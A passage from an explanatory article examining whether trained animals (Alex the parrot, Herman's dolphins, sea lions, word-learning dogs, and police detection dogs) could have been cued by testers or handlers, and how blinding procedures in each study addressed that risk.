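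The transfer test and the extra trials show that Alex's answers depended on both the objects and the question, but not that he worked the answers out himself. A tester can see at once what two new objects have in common, and so could cue Alex about a pompom as easily as about a wooden triangle. If he had been reading the testers, his scores on unfamiliar objects could have been just as high.

### Testers who knew the answer

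The same/different test was not fully blind, because the tester could see the objects. However, a teacher and an animal who practise the same task for months can develop private habits, such as a pause before the right answer. Using testers who had never taught the topic reduces this danger, because they will not share those habits.

Clever Hans could pass with a questioner who had never taught him, as long as that person knew the answer. Separating teachers from testers is therefore no substitute for keeping the answer from the tester.

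Mixing the questions addresses a different problem, which Pepperberg calls "expectation cuing". If a whole session is about colour, the animal only has to choose among a few colour words, so it may score higher than its knowledge warrants. Alex had to switch between counting, naming and comparing, and could answer with any word he knew. In her later review, Pepperberg lists this among the main advantages of testing an animal that can answer in words. The advantage was smaller for same/different, because he could tell from the question which kind of word to use. His first words show that he understood this, so in practice he was choosing from three answers rather than 80.

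### How much a cue would have to convey

Hans tapped through the possible numbers in order, so he only needed a cue to stop. The same slight movement of the questioner's head would work whether the answer was four or eleven.

Alex answered with one word rather than running through his vocabulary until someone reacted, so a cue would have had to tell him which word to say before he spoke. The information needed can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one of 80 equally likely labels takes log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits. Published counts of his object labels range from about 50 to over 100, but this changes the result little, giving between 5.6 and 6.6 bits.

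Choosing one of three category labels requires only log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information. Three distinguishable signals would be enough to cue the answer, and they would not have to work every time. If Alex had caught a clear cue on 54 of the 99 familiar pairs and guessed on the other 45, he would have got 54 plus 15 right, matching his actual score of 69. To match his score on the unfamiliar pairs, he would have needed a cue on about 70 of the 96.

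Besides carrying enough bits, a cue needs a meaning. People naturally relax when a horse reaches the number they are waiting for, but they have no natural posture that distinguishes "material" from "shape". Alex would have had to learn an arbitrary code, and the testers would have had to use it consistently without knowing it. Pepperberg thanks twelve secondary trainers in her paper, and it is hard to see how several of them could have come to share such a code by accident.

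Silent speech is the most plausible exception. A tester thinking "shape" might begin to form the word with her lips, which could give Alex the whole answer, however large the vocabulary. Alex had spent years watching people say these words at close range. A convincing test would therefore need a tester who did not know the word Alex was supposed to say.

### Words that strangers did not know

Alex's odd vocabulary made such a test possible. He called an apple "banerry", an almond "cork nut" and a toy car "truck". A stranger who held up an apple would not know Alex's word for it, and if she mouthed anything, it would be "apple". Pepperberg reports in a note that people unfamiliar with Alex and these labels questioned him in this way, and that he gave the right word on the first try for four of five objects.

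The psychologist Diana Reiss, a friend of Pepperberg's, told Talbot about a similar experience. At their first meeting, Reiss was left alone with Alex, held up a small red toy car and asked him what it was. Alex answered "truck", though she was thinking "car".

Alex had 80 words to choose from, so four right answers out of five are very unlikely to be luck. This is better evidence against cueing in object naming than the choice of testers is, though it comes from a handful of informal trials. Pepperberg does not report whether anyone who knew the labels was in the room with the strangers, and Reiss's story describes a single trial. Neither case involved same/different questions. One of the answers in that task, "mah-mah", was a private word, but any English speaker could have cued "colour" or "shape".

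Pepperberg could easily have blinded the testers in the main study. A student could have put each pair in a box open only on Alex's side, like the Gardners' cabinet. The tester would still have been there to talk to him, which mattered to Pepperberg because she thinks social animals answer better in company.

### Mistakes by the testers

In about one trial in 20, particularly during student exam periods, a tester scolded Alex for a correct answer. Alex then repeated the answer, even though the procedure encouraged him to change it after a "No!", and the tester noticed her mistake. Pepperberg concedes that these mistakes were not a formal blind test but says they produced the same results.

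Unlike Basso, who chose whatever number his keeper had in mind, Alex stuck to the right word while the person in front of him believed it was wrong, so he was not simply trying to please her.

The mistakes that came to light were those in which Alex disagreed with the tester. Suppose a student tester thought the answer was "colour" when it was "shape", and Alex picked up her expectation and said "colour". She would have praised him and moved on to the next question. The principal trainer, who had her back to the objects, could not have corrected her. Unless somebody later checked the answers against the list of pairs, the trial would have counted as a success. A fair test would need testers who had been given wrong answers in advance, and a record of everything Alex said to them.

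### Unclear speech and rote answers

When a parrot speaks unclearly, a listener hoping for the right word may hear it. Pepperberg protected the results against this better than against cueing. She tested a new word only once Alex said it so clearly that, according to Discover's *Polly Wanna Ph.D.?*, different observers agreed 90 per cent of the time on what he was saying. The principal trainer also had to report each word without knowing which one was correct. If she had heard every unclear word as one of the three category labels, she would have been right about a third of the time, so wishful hearing on her part cannot explain a score of 82 per cent. This does not rule out wishful hearing by the tester, who also heard Alex and knew the correct answer. Pepperberg does not explain what happened when the tester and the trainer heard different words.

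One scoring rule was more generous. If Alex said "cork" instead of answering, the tester counted it as an error, but if he said "I want cork" she treated it as a request and waited for his answer. Pepperberg had some grounds for this, since in an earlier study he wanted what he asked for about three-quarters of the time. But the rule let him delay answering while he watched the tester, which could give an animal looking for a cue more time to find one.

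Terrace, who had studied Nim, made a different objection. In *A Thinking Bird, or Just Another Birdbrain?*, Smith (1999) quotes him calling Alex's behaviour "a rote response" and "a complex discriminative performance". Terrace thought Alex was a smart bird whose answers would seem less impressive if he did not sound human.

Alex did learn something by rote in another experiment. Pepperberg tried to teach him a string of eight number words, adapted from Korean, without connecting them to any objects. He took nine months to learn the string, although he usually produced a recognisable new label within a few weeks. Afterwards he recited it whenever he heard "Say number?" but never learned to count with it. His same/different answers, by contrast, changed with the question and worked for objects he had never handled.

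That is evidence against "rote", but "complex discriminative performance" could still be a fair description. Terrace and Pepperberg disagree more about how much thought Alex's performance required than about what he did. Pepperberg did not claim that Alex had language, and told Smith that she avoided the issue.

### Relying on a single parrot

All these results come from one bird. Clive Wynne, an animal psychologist, asked Talbot why no other parrot had done what Alex did, and said that a science should not rely on one animal. Alex Kacelnik, who studies tool-making crows at Oxford, made the point more gently. Researchers test several animals to distinguish what is typical of a species from what is exceptional about an individual or a method.

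Whether the objection holds depends on what Pepperberg's study claims. One parrot is enough to show that a Grey parrot can do something, provided that the test is sound, and the 195 pairs in the main tests make it very unlikely that Alex was guessing. But even more trials with Alex could not show how many other Greys could do the same.

In Lafeber's *Replication In The Lab*, Pepperberg replies that Alex was chosen at random from eight parrots in the shop, not picked for his intelligence. She thinks his upbringing made the difference, since for his first 15 years he was the only bird in the laboratory and people talked to him for eight hours a day. Her later parrots grew up with Alex, who interrupted them and told them to talk clearly. By 2008 Griffin, the more promising of the two parrots she still had, knew about a dozen words for objects, while Alex had known about 50.

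This reasonably explains why there has been no second Alex, but it also makes his results difficult to check. Alex died in 2007, so nobody can repeat the same/different test on him with a tester who cannot see the objects. Another laboratory would have to spend years raising and teaching a parrot before it could run the test. Kacelnik called parrots "the opposite of fruit flies" because they live so long, and thought Pepperberg's career too risky to recommend to young scientists.

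### Griffin and the hidden nuts

Pepperberg's later work with Griffin relied less on speech. In *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?* (2018), Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues gave him a task that psychologists had designed for children. Two experimenters set out two pairs of cups and, behind a screen, hid a nut in one cup of each pair. They then removed the screen and showed Griffin that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair therefore had to contain a nut, while each cup in the remaining pair had an even chance of containing one. Griffin chose the certain cup in 15 of 16 trials. If he had avoided the empty cup and guessed among the other three, he would have been right about a third of the time. Among children aged two and a half to five, the most successful age group chose the certain cup in 76 per cent of trials.

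The blinding was weaker than in Alex's tests. The experimenters had hidden the nuts themselves and sat facing Griffin while he chose, so they could have cued him. Cups are easier to cue than words, because a tester can indicate a place on a tray without a code, by leaning slightly towards it. A research assistant from outside the study later scored the videos and agreed with the experimenters about every choice, but it is easy to see which cup a parrot has opened, and the agreement does not rule out cueing.

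As a precaution, Pepperberg and colleagues had the experimenters look only at Griffin while he chose. Earlier research suggests that parrots do not follow a person's gaze when the objects are close together and the person's head is about 30 centimetres away, but it does not rule out other cues, such as a movement of the shoulders.

A further experiment provides a better check for cueing, though it was designed to test whether Griffin had simply learned to choose the cup beside the empty one. In eight of the trials, the experimenters hid a single nut in one of two pairs of cups, then showed him an empty cup from the other pair. He never chose the cup beside it. Six times he chose from the pair with the nut, where he could not infer which cup held it. The experimenters knew, so if he had been reading them he should have found the nut nearly every time. He found it four times. A guessing parrot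 would do at least that well about a third of the time, so there is no sign of cueing here, but cueing could easily go undetected in only six trials.

In 2025 Pepperberg and Hartsfield repeated the cup task with three more Greys in *A test of inference by exclusion in grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*. The birds were Athena, from Pepperberg's laboratory, and two companion parrots, Pepper and Franco. Pepperberg wrote for Lafeber that all three did at least as well as five-year-old children, and that Pepper did slightly better than Griffin on an easier version with three cups.

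The replication makes it much less likely that Griffin was an exception. It is not independent, since Pepperberg ran both studies and, as Talbot mentions, Pepper belongs to her friends the Hartsfields, one of whom is the co-author. Testing more birds also does not fix a weakness in the procedure, because testers who can cue one parrot can cue four. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites studies by other research groups in which Greys solved simpler tasks of this kind, so the evidence that they can find food by elimination does not come only from Pepperberg's birds. The evidence for spoken answers to "What's same?" and "What's different?" still comes from Alex.

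## Dolphins given signs by people with covered eyes

Someone who signs to a dolphin to fetch a hoop has to know the command, so the experimenter cannot hide it from her as the Gardners hid slides from the people who asked the chimpanzee Washoe to name what was on them. The experimenter can only try to make sure that the dolphin gets the command from the sign, not from her glance at the hoop or from the way she relaxes when the dolphin swims in the right direction.

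The psychologist Louis Herman faced this problem at the Kewalo Basin Marine Mammal Laboratory in Honolulu. With Douglas Richards and James Wolz, he taught artificial languages to two young bottlenose dolphins. Akeakamai, known as Ake, learned a trainer's arm and hand gestures, and Phoenix learned computer-generated sounds played through an underwater speaker. The commands were two to five words long, and observers who did not know the command reported what the dolphin did. According to the abstract of the 1984 paper, which appears in X-Ray Mag's *Dolphins comprehend sentences*, the tests controlled for context, other nonlinguistic cues and observer bias, and the dolphins scored far above chance.

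The Los Angeles Times article *Dolphins Are Getting the Word From Trainers* reports that the dolphin Ake scored 23 out of 24 on one set of commands. *What Laboratory Research has Told Us about Dolphin Cognition* (Herman, 2010) puts the chance of guessing a three-sign instruction at 11 per cent in a later study with another dolphin. At that rate, Ake would have got two or three right by luck. Since luck is an unlikely explanation for her score, the question is whether she was using the signs or something else about the person making them.

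Phoenix's language partly controlled for cues from a person's face or posture, because it consisted of sounds played through a loudspeaker. But according to *Animal & Human Language*, a course text, the people who played the sounds worked in an underwater room with a window onto the tank, so Phoenix may still have been able to see them.

### What the goggles prevented

Ake's trainers wore opaque goggles. The course text says this stopped the dolphins from seeing the trainers' eyes, but blocking the trainers' view of the tank was probably more important.

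In a later experiment, reported in *Bottlenosed Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) Comprehend the Referent of Both Static and Dynamic*, Pack and Herman (2004) had two dolphins choose between two objects while a person looked or pointed at one of them. The dolphins made almost no errors when the person turned her head, even if they could see nothing else of her. When she moved only her eyes, they scored at chance. A trainer in dark glasses might therefore still give away the correct hoop by turning towards it, unless the glasses also keep her from seeing where it is.

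Not every dolphin follows such signals at once. *Comprehension of signs by dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* tested six captive dolphins without training. Three beat chance at following pointing in the first 12 trials, and two at following a turn of the head and eyes. Ake was much better at following such signals. Herman reports that when a trainer pointed at a hoop and then signed "under", Ake swam under the hoop as reliably as if the trainer had used the sign for "hoop". A trainer's unintended lean towards an object could therefore have served in place of the sign for that object.

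A trainer wearing goggles could still have remembered where the objects were before she put the goggles on. In the laboratory's later experiments, however, the objects floated freely, and an assistant moved them between trials to keep them near the dolphin. The trainer's memory of their positions would soon have been out of date, as long as she kept her goggles on.

A trainer's lean would have been especially useful to Ake when she answered questions. The trainer signed the name of an object and then a question sign, and Ake pressed a paddle on her right if the object was in the tank or one on her left if it was not. Guessing would be right half the time. With one object in the tank, Ake was right in 92 per cent of 36 trials where the answer was yes and 94 per cent of 18 where it was no. With three objects, her scores fell to 72 and 78 per cent. Herman does not say in his review whether the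 trainer could see the tank, but a trainer who could see three objects would still have known the answer, so Ake's scores should have held up better if she had been relying on the trainer.

### A trial with the "repeat" sign

Mercado, Murray and colleagues describe the laboratory's 1990s procedure in detail in *Memory for recent actions in the bottlenosed dolphin (Tursiops truncatus)*. They taught two dolphins, Elele and Hiapo, a gesture that meant "do again what you have just done".

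Each trial had two commands. The trainer stood at the tank wall in opaque goggles, and an assistant, out of the dolphin's sight, read her the first command from a list. An experimenter on an enclosed platform above the tank told her over a loudspeaker when to sign it. If the dolphin performed the action correctly, the experimenter told the trainer, who blew a whistle to call it back. The assistant gave her the second command, either "repeat" or a different action, only after that, so the trainer did not know during the first action whether she would be asking for it again.

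A scorer on the platform, who knew neither command, chose a label for the dolphin's second action from a fixed set. If the label matched the command, the trainer learned that the dolphin was right and gave it a fish. She could not encourage it halfway through because she could not see what it was doing.

In the first tests, Elele repeated her action correctly in 104 of 120 trials (87 per cent) and Hiapo in 86 of 138 (62 per cent). The main test added 32 actions. For these, Mercado and colleagues list scores that add up to 114 out of 127 for Elele (90 per cent) and 62 out of 109 for Hiapo (57 per cent). Each set contained eight actions, so a dolphin choosing among them at random would be right about one time in eight. A strong cue from the trainers should have helped Hiapo as much as Elele, unless he was worse at noticing it.

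One remaining weakness was that the scorer, though he did not know the commands, could presumably see the first action. If the second action was ambiguous, he might have been inclined to call it a repetition, since half the trials in the main test were repeats. A film showing only the second action would have prevented this.

The other weakness was that the trainer usually knew the right response to "repeat", because she had signed the first action a few seconds earlier. In training, she had sometimes followed "repeat" with the sign for the correct action as a hint. In the tests, she might have started to make that sign without meaning to, and these dolphins could recognise gestures from very little information.

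### Actions the dolphins chose for themselves

One part of the main test avoided the second weakness. Elele and Hiapo also knew a sign for doing any action they chose, except one they had recently done in response to that sign. When the trainer followed this sign with "repeat", the dolphin had to repeat the action it had chosen. The trainer had not named that action and, with her eyes covered, had not seen it, so she was blind to the right response, although she might have learned something about it from the sound of the splash.

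Elele repeated her own choice in three of four trials, and Hiapo did so in one of four. Even with a one-in-eight chance of guessing right on each trial, Elele would get three or more right by luck less than 1% of the time. Her real chance of guessing right was probably lower, because in an earlier study she had performed 61 different actions in response to this sign. Unfortunately, each dolphin had only four trials.

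Herman describes a similar study on a larger scale, in which Phoenix could perform five actions on a floating object, such as leaping over it or touching it with her tail. A trainer named one action and then gave three more signs, each meaning either "repeat" or "don't repeat". After "don't repeat", Phoenix could choose any of the other four actions, so a later "repeat" referred to an action she had chosen herself. Half of the possible sequences of these three signs include a repeat of this kind.

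Phoenix completed about 80 per cent of 160 sequences. If the orders were equally common and she got the first action right, she would have completed about one in eight by guessing. Even if all her failures came in the 80 sequences that required her to repeat her own choice, she completed about 48 of those 80. This would be strong evidence against cueing if the trainer could not see the tank, but Herman does not say whether the trainer wore goggles.

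### Trainers on a television screen

Herman's group also limited what the dolphins could see of the trainer. They put a small television behind an underwater window and showed a trainer signing live. Neither dolphin had seen television before. Ake carried out 12 of 14 instructions correctly. Phoenix, who had learned a language of sounds but also knew some single gestures, carried out 18 of 19.

The researchers then showed Ake less of the trainer, first only her arms and hands and then only her hands. Finally they blacked out the trainer, leaving only the two yellow sponge balls she held, which appeared on the black-and-white screen as white circles tracing the gestures. Ake did about as well as before in the first two stages. She did worse with the circles, but still well above chance and at least as well as all the laboratory's staff except the most senior trainers. Herman gives no percentages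 for these stages.

The two white circles did not show the trainer's head movements or shifts in weight, so Ake evidently did not need those cues. But the circles still moved at the trainer's speed and stopped when she stopped. Because the picture was live, a trainer who knew what Ake was doing could have hesitated or hurried in response. Playing recordings would rule this out, since a recorded trainer cannot react to the dolphin.

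Using television also did not reduce the risk of biased scoring, because a judge who knew that the trainer had signed "leap" could score a poor leap as generously as one standing at the tank.

### Sea lions and the signer's foot

Ronald Schusterman's group taught a similar gestural language to California sea lions. Schusterman and Krieger (1984) report in *California Sea Lions Are Capable of Semantic Comprehension* that after two years a female called Rocky understood 20 signs in 190 three-sign combinations. A younger male, Bucky, understood 16 signs in 64 combinations. For example, "black ball mouth" meant that Rocky should go to the black ball and put her open mouth on it.

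Experiments with sea lions also need to guard against cues, because the animals can use human gestures, as *California Sea Lions (Zalophus californianus) Can Follow Human Finger Points and Glances* (Arkwright, Malassis and colleagues, 2016) reports. Gisiner and Schusterman (1992) write in *Combinatorial Relationships Learned by a Language-Trained Sea Lion* that Schusterman's later work with Rocky used a "double-blind procedure". They refer to earlier papers for the details and do not say which two people lacked which information.

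Their account does show that the signer could have influenced Rocky without a look or a gesture. She waited in contact with the signer's foot, and he pulled it away when she was to carry out the command. After the sign for an object, she looked around for it, usually for a second or two but sometimes for up to ten, then returned for the next sign. If the signer could see her searching, he could have delayed the next sign until she found the right object. He could also have tensed his foot without noticing. Giving the signs at fixed intervals would have prevented the first problem, and having Rocky wait at a target on the wall would have prevented the second. Phoenix waited at such a target between actions in the "repeat" study, though Herman used it to stop her from remembering an action by her posture.

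Rocky's mistakes suggest that she was not relying much on unintentional cues from the signer. Gisiner and Schusterman sometimes gave her familiar signs in an unfamiliar order, such as "cube small mouth" instead of "small cube mouth". The meaning is clear enough to a person, and a signer who was guiding her to the small cube this way could have done so with either order. But Rocky stayed where she was in all seven trials with this pattern. Across 70 trials with unfamiliar orders, she stayed put in 55, and in the other 15 her response fitted only one of the signs.

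These trials were not designed to test for cues. The signer knew that the order was wrong, and he may have behaved differently because he expected Rocky to be confused. She received no fish for these trials whatever she did.

### Blindfolds and copied sounds

At the Dolphin Research Center in the Florida Keys, researchers covered a dolphin's eyes instead of a person's. The Los Angeles Times article *Dolphins' ability to mimic one another is tested in new 'blindfold' study* (2011) describes a trainer, Emily Guarino, putting latex eye cups on a male called Tanner. A second trainer then had Tanner's companion, Kibby, perform an action, such as slapping his fins on the water, which Tanner had to copy.

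The eye cups ruled out all visual cues from Kibby and the trainers. Tanner could still hear and feel, and Guarino was close enough to notice what Kibby was doing. Sound was also a legitimate source of information, because slapping fins are noisy. According to an encyclopedia entry from EBSCO, later research at the centre found that a dolphin copied actions accurately when it recognised their sounds, and used echolocation when it did not. The experiment could rule out help from the trainer beside Tanner only if she could not see or hear Kibby. The scorer would also need to see Tanner but not Kibby, or he might interpret a vague splash as the right action.

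Vocal imitation is easier to check because it leaves a recording. Richards, Wolz and Herman (1984), in *Vocal mimicry of computer-generated sounds and vocal labeling of objects by a bottlenosed dolphin*, trained Ake to copy electronic sounds with her whistle. She also copied some new sounds the first time she heard them. A machine produced the sounds, so no person had to demonstrate them.

But the judges were not blind. Herman says they listened through headphones and compared the original with Ake's copy on an oscilloscope, which displays sounds as traces on a screen. They made their decisions on the spot and checked them later against the recordings. Twice they accepted a copy that had the right contour but was an octave too high or too low. The shifts may reflect a real ability, since Phoenix later recognised simple tunes that the researchers had shifted by an octave. But judges who hoped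 Ake would succeed might also have accepted these copies too readily.

A listener who heard only Ake's copy could try to pick the original from, say, ten sounds, where a guess would be right one time in ten. Ake has died, but anyone with the recordings could still run this test.

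## Dogs whose owners are out of sight or misinformed

The person who tells a dog to fetch a ball, like the trainer who signs to a dolphin, has to know what she is asking for, but she does not have to be in view when the dog chooses. A dog can fetch a toy from another room, so a researcher can put a wall between the dog and everyone who knows the right answer.

Keeping the handler out of sight is harder with a police dog, because the handler normally walks beside it during a search and interprets its behaviour. Some researchers have therefore left the handler with the dog but given her false information, to see whether the dog's choices follow what she believes.

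### Rico fetches toys from the next room

Rico, a pet border collie, reportedly knew the names of more than 200 objects, mostly children's toys and balls. His owners started teaching him when he was ten months old. They put three objects around their flat, asked for one, and gave him food or a game if he brought it. At home they could have been helping him without realising it.

In *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004) tested a dog named Rico without visual cues from his owner or the experimenter. They randomly divided 200 of his objects into 20 sets of ten. Rico and his owner waited in one room while the experimenter laid out a set in another. The experimenter then rejoined them and told the owner to ask Rico for two randomly chosen objects from the set, one after the other. Rico could not see either person while he searched.

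He brought the right object 37 times out of 40, when he would have been right about four times by guessing. Because the requests were a random sample, his score suggests that he knew about 185 of the 200 names.

The owner knew the name but had not seen where the objects lay. The experimenter had seen them and was with Rico when the owner spoke. However, a useful cue from the experimenter would have had to indicate one of ten places in a room Rico had not yet entered. Scoring also required little judgement, because Rico brought an object back in his mouth.

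Kaminski and colleagues then tested whether Rico could work out what a new name meant. In each of ten sessions, they put one new toy among seven familiar ones. The owner first asked for a familiar toy, which discouraged Rico from grabbing the new one just because it was new. On the second or third request, she used a name he had never heard. He brought the new toy in seven of the ten sessions, whereas by guessing he would have brought it in one or two.

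Kaminski and colleagues call this "fast mapping", a term from research on children, who can form a rough idea of a word's meaning after hearing it once. The evidence that Rico remembered the new names is weaker. Four weeks later, they tested him on toys he had got right, placing each among four familiar toys and four he had never seen. He succeeded in three of six sessions. A dog that ruled out the familiar toys and guessed among the other five would do at least that well about 10 per cent of the time. In a second round, with other toys and a delay of ten minutes, Rico succeeded four times out of six, which a dog guessing in the same way would match or beat less than 2 per cent of the time.

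Even the second result doesn't show that Rico had connected each name with its toy. Apart from the familiar toys, the target was the only one he had fetched before, and he could have chosen it for that reason. In a stricter test, two recently named toys are placed side by side and the dog is asked for one of them. Another dog, Bailey, passed tests like Rico's but repeatedly failed this one.

### Word-learning dogs after Rico

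Chaser, another border collie, also chose a new toy from among familiar ones when she heard a new name. Two dogs are a very small sample, and Kaminski and colleagues did not know whether Rico was exceptionally intelligent or had just had an unusual amount of practice.

*A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence* (2023) describes a five-year search that found 41 dogs whose knowledge of object names the researchers could verify. Most knew more than 15 names when tested. Only three of the 35 owners who completed a questionnaire had a professional background in dog training. The researchers measured each dog's accuracy the first time it encountered the test set-up, and they warn that the owner's excitement could have influenced the score. Excitement could affect a dog's performance even if the owner gave no hint about which toy to take.

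Researchers call such dogs Gifted Word Learners. In *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names*, Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2021) gave six of them a week to learn the names of six new toys, and then a week to learn 12. The dogs typically learned the names and still remembered them after one and two months. For *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them* (2024), the owners of five dogs kept the 12 toys out of reach for another two years, and the dogs still knew some of the names when tested again. The long gap makes the test harder for the dog but doesn't protect against cues, because an owner who can see the toys can help her dog just as easily after two years.

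Most dogs learn far fewer names. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)* (2023) concerns dogs that, according to their owners, responded to at least two names and on average to no more than five. Each dog chose between two objects, which makes cueing easier than with Rico's ten. In one condition, a panel blocked the owner's view, so she knew the name but could not see which side the named object was on. The other condition had no panel. Comparing the two measures how much the owner's view of the objects affects the dog's performance, which Rico's test could not do because his owner was always out of sight. The researchers also compared where the dogs looked with what they fetched, since a dog may recognise a name and still prefer the other toy.

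A newer experiment made no request of the dogs. In *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs* (2026), caretakers played with their dogs for two weeks using four toys, only two of which they named. The dogs then had 90 seconds to explore those toys and two new ones while the caretakers stayed passive. The ten word-learning dogs and 21 typical dogs did not differ significantly in how they explored the named and unnamed toys. Without a request, caretakers have no right answer to give away, although a passive caretaker who knows which toys have names can still look at the named ones.

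In all these methods, the owner still knows the word. Soundboards, sets of buttons that each play a recorded word, could change this. If the buttons look alike and the people present wear headphones, nobody in the room needs to know which word the dog has heard. Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024), in *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?*, studied dogs trained with soundboards.

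### Searching for scents that were not there

A detection dog's handler usually has his own suspicions, which can matter a great deal. According to NPR's *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs* (2017), police in most American states may search a car if a certified drug dog "alerts" to it (signals a scent, for example by sitting or barking).

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested whether a handler's beliefs could produce alerts where there was no target scent. Eighteen dog-handler teams, all certified to find drugs, explosives or both, each searched four rooms of a church twice, for a total of 144 searches. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper would mark a scent's location in two of the rooms. As part of the deception, they also showed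 the handlers sealed bags of marijuana and gunpowder, according to Officer.com's *Study: Police K-9s Can be Misled by Handlers* (2011).

In fact, the researchers had hidden no drugs or explosives, and they had picked a church because it was unlikely ever to have held any. One room had red paper, and another had hidden sausage and tennis balls as decoys to attract the dogs. A third had red paper where the decoys were hidden, and the fourth had neither paper nor decoys.

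Every alert was therefore wrong, and the handlers reported 225. Erowid's *False Alerts* lists 21 searches without an alert, so 85 per cent of the searches had at least one.

The average number of alerts did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but the locations of the alerts did. In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else. They also reported more alerts at the paper than at the sausage and tennis balls.

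Lit and colleagues say, in a passage reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*, that the "overwhelming number" of wrong alerts confirms the effect of handlers' beliefs. The number alone cannot confirm this, because the handlers had reason to expect scents in all four rooms. Some teams might have called many false alerts whatever the handlers believed. To test this, the researchers would have needed a group of handlers who thought the rooms were empty.

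The locations are better evidence, since detection dogs have no obvious reason to sit beside red paper. The dogs may have noticed the smell of whoever put it there. Using the same paper with handlers who thought it meant nothing would have tested that explanation.

### The dog's mistake or the handler's

UC Davis (2011), the university where Lit worked, explained that an observer recorded a location whenever the handler believed the dog had alerted. There was no separate record of what the dog did. A handler might have slowed down near the paper or stared at it, and the dog might have sat in response, which would be a Clever Hans effect. Alternatively, the dog might have given the paper an ordinary sniff, which the handler took for an alert because he expected one. The error would then be in the record, as it may have been with the students who thought their rats were bright. Keeping the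 observer ignorant of the experiment's purpose would not help, because the handler had already decided what counted as an alert.

The same ambiguity arises in court. In *Cueing and Probable Cause*, Ensminger and Papet (2011) describe a Nebraska case in which a trooper testified that his dog, Robbie, had alerted to a car by sniffing parts of it more intensely. He admitted that perhaps only someone who knew the dog would recognise this. Robbie had been trained to signal by scratching, and he had not scratched. Defence experts thought the trooper's movements could explain the sniffing, and the court held that an alert must be something others can observe. Ensminger and Papet add that a handler may claim an alert when he knows there was none, which Lit's experiment also could not detect.

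Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* (2026) said that a dog's response can be subtle or ambiguous, and that they interpret it from their experience of that particular dog. A stranger watching a video might therefore miss a real alert, but could still record whether the dog sat down.

Lit called for a repeat of the experiment with video, and later researchers have used video to separate the dog's behaviour from the handler's report. In the field tests for *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings* (2023), two experimenters watched the recordings independently. They counted a dog's alert as correct only if it sniffed the infected sample and then sat, or stood and stared for two seconds. They recorded the handler's calls separately. Scoring this way would have resolved much of the ambiguity in Lit's church experiment, ideally with the red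 paper masked so that the scorers could not form the same expectation as the handlers.

### Trainers' objections and later trials

Many trainers were angry about the experiment. Mark Rispoli, legal counsel to a California association of detection-dog handlers, told Officer.com that it was "worthless" because the teams "couldn't possibly win", but a team could win by reporting nothing, and teams did so in 21 searches. He also argued that a properly trained dog is not influenced by its handler, but the experiment set out to test that claim, so it is not a good reason to dismiss the result. Steve Brewer, a former police dog handler, was not surprised by the findings and said skilled handlers learn to control their body language.

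The complaint about deception is stronger. A researcher had told the handlers that scents might be there, and a marker showed them where. Handlers in real searches are more often unsure, as DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) observe in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*. The deception also made the work hard to repeat. Lit told NPR that the study was "a real career-ender", and handlers would not cooperate with her on further research.

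A blog post, *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014), describes a rival study from 2012 in which dogs found target scents regardless of what their handlers believed. False alerts seemed to increase with the handlers' beliefs, though not significantly. A dog may pass a test of finding real scents and still give false alerts in a room that has none.

DeChant and colleagues varied how much handlers knew without misleading any of them. They recruited 20 professional and 39 sport scent-detection teams. Each team searched three areas; the first two contained one target each, and the third was empty. Half of the handlers knew that there were exactly two targets and that one area had none. The others knew only that they would search three areas.

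In the empty area, eight professional and 20 sport teams called at least one false alert. Handlers who knew that one area was empty called false alerts about as often as those who didn't. Knowing did affect the search, though. Sport teams whose handlers didn't know spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area, and their dogs looked back at the handler about three times as often.

This is weak evidence that beliefs do not cause false alerts, because the instructions may not have changed the handlers' beliefs. In a later survey, the two groups gave similar answers about whether they had expected a scent in the third area. Many teams had also missed a target earlier, so a handler who knew there were two could reasonably have kept looking for the second. Among the sport teams, eight handlers with the information had found both targets before reaching the empty area. Two of them still called an alert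 there, which suggests that not every false alert comes from a handler's expectation.

DeChant and colleagues also ran what they call single-blind and double-blind searches with 53 of the teams. In both, the judge knew where the target was and the handler did not. The judge watched the single-blind search but faced a wall during the double-blind one. The teams' accuracy was statistically similar in the two searches. The judge was a researcher who understood unintentional cues, and DeChant and colleagues accept that a less impartial judge might still give such cues.

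Fred Helfers, a retired police handler, designed a stricter certification test for an association in the Pacific Northwest. Nobody in the room, including the person running the test, knows where the drugs are. Helfers rolls dice to decide where to hide them, so the handlers cannot guess a pattern. Sometimes several searches in a row have no drugs. He told NPR that some new teams had failed when this happened because the handlers "overworked" a car, taking the dog around it again and again until they saw something that might not have been there.

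In an explosives trial in *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability* (2026), the handler had even less opportunity to interfere. Neither he nor the chief operator knew which box held the target, and he turned his back while the dog searched. The operator watched by video and entered the number of the box where the dog alerted. The software showed a green or red light only after this entry, to signal whether the handler should reward the dog. This procedure prevents the handler from cueing or misreporting an alert, but few police searches resemble it.

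### Owners who knew which pot to choose

Pet owners have also taken part in experiments on cueing, often without affecting their dogs' choices. In a common test, an experimenter points at one of two containers and the dog chooses between them while its owner sits behind it. Marc Hauser's group was worried enough about owners to exclude 19 per cent of its trials because the owner or experimenter had not followed the procedure, for example by releasing the dog too early.

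Schmidjell, Range and colleagues (2012), in *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, tested whether such precautions were necessary. They told owners that only one of two flowerpots contained food, when in fact both always did. They also told them not to influence their dogs, and then divided 69 dogs into four groups:

- In one group, the owners wore blindfolds and earphones, so they did not know where the experimenter had pointed.
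- Owners in another group believed that the experimenter was pointing at the pot with food.
- A third set of owners believed that she was pointing at the empty pot and that the dog should find the food by smell.
- In the last group, the experimenter told the owner which pot supposedly held the food, and did not point at all.

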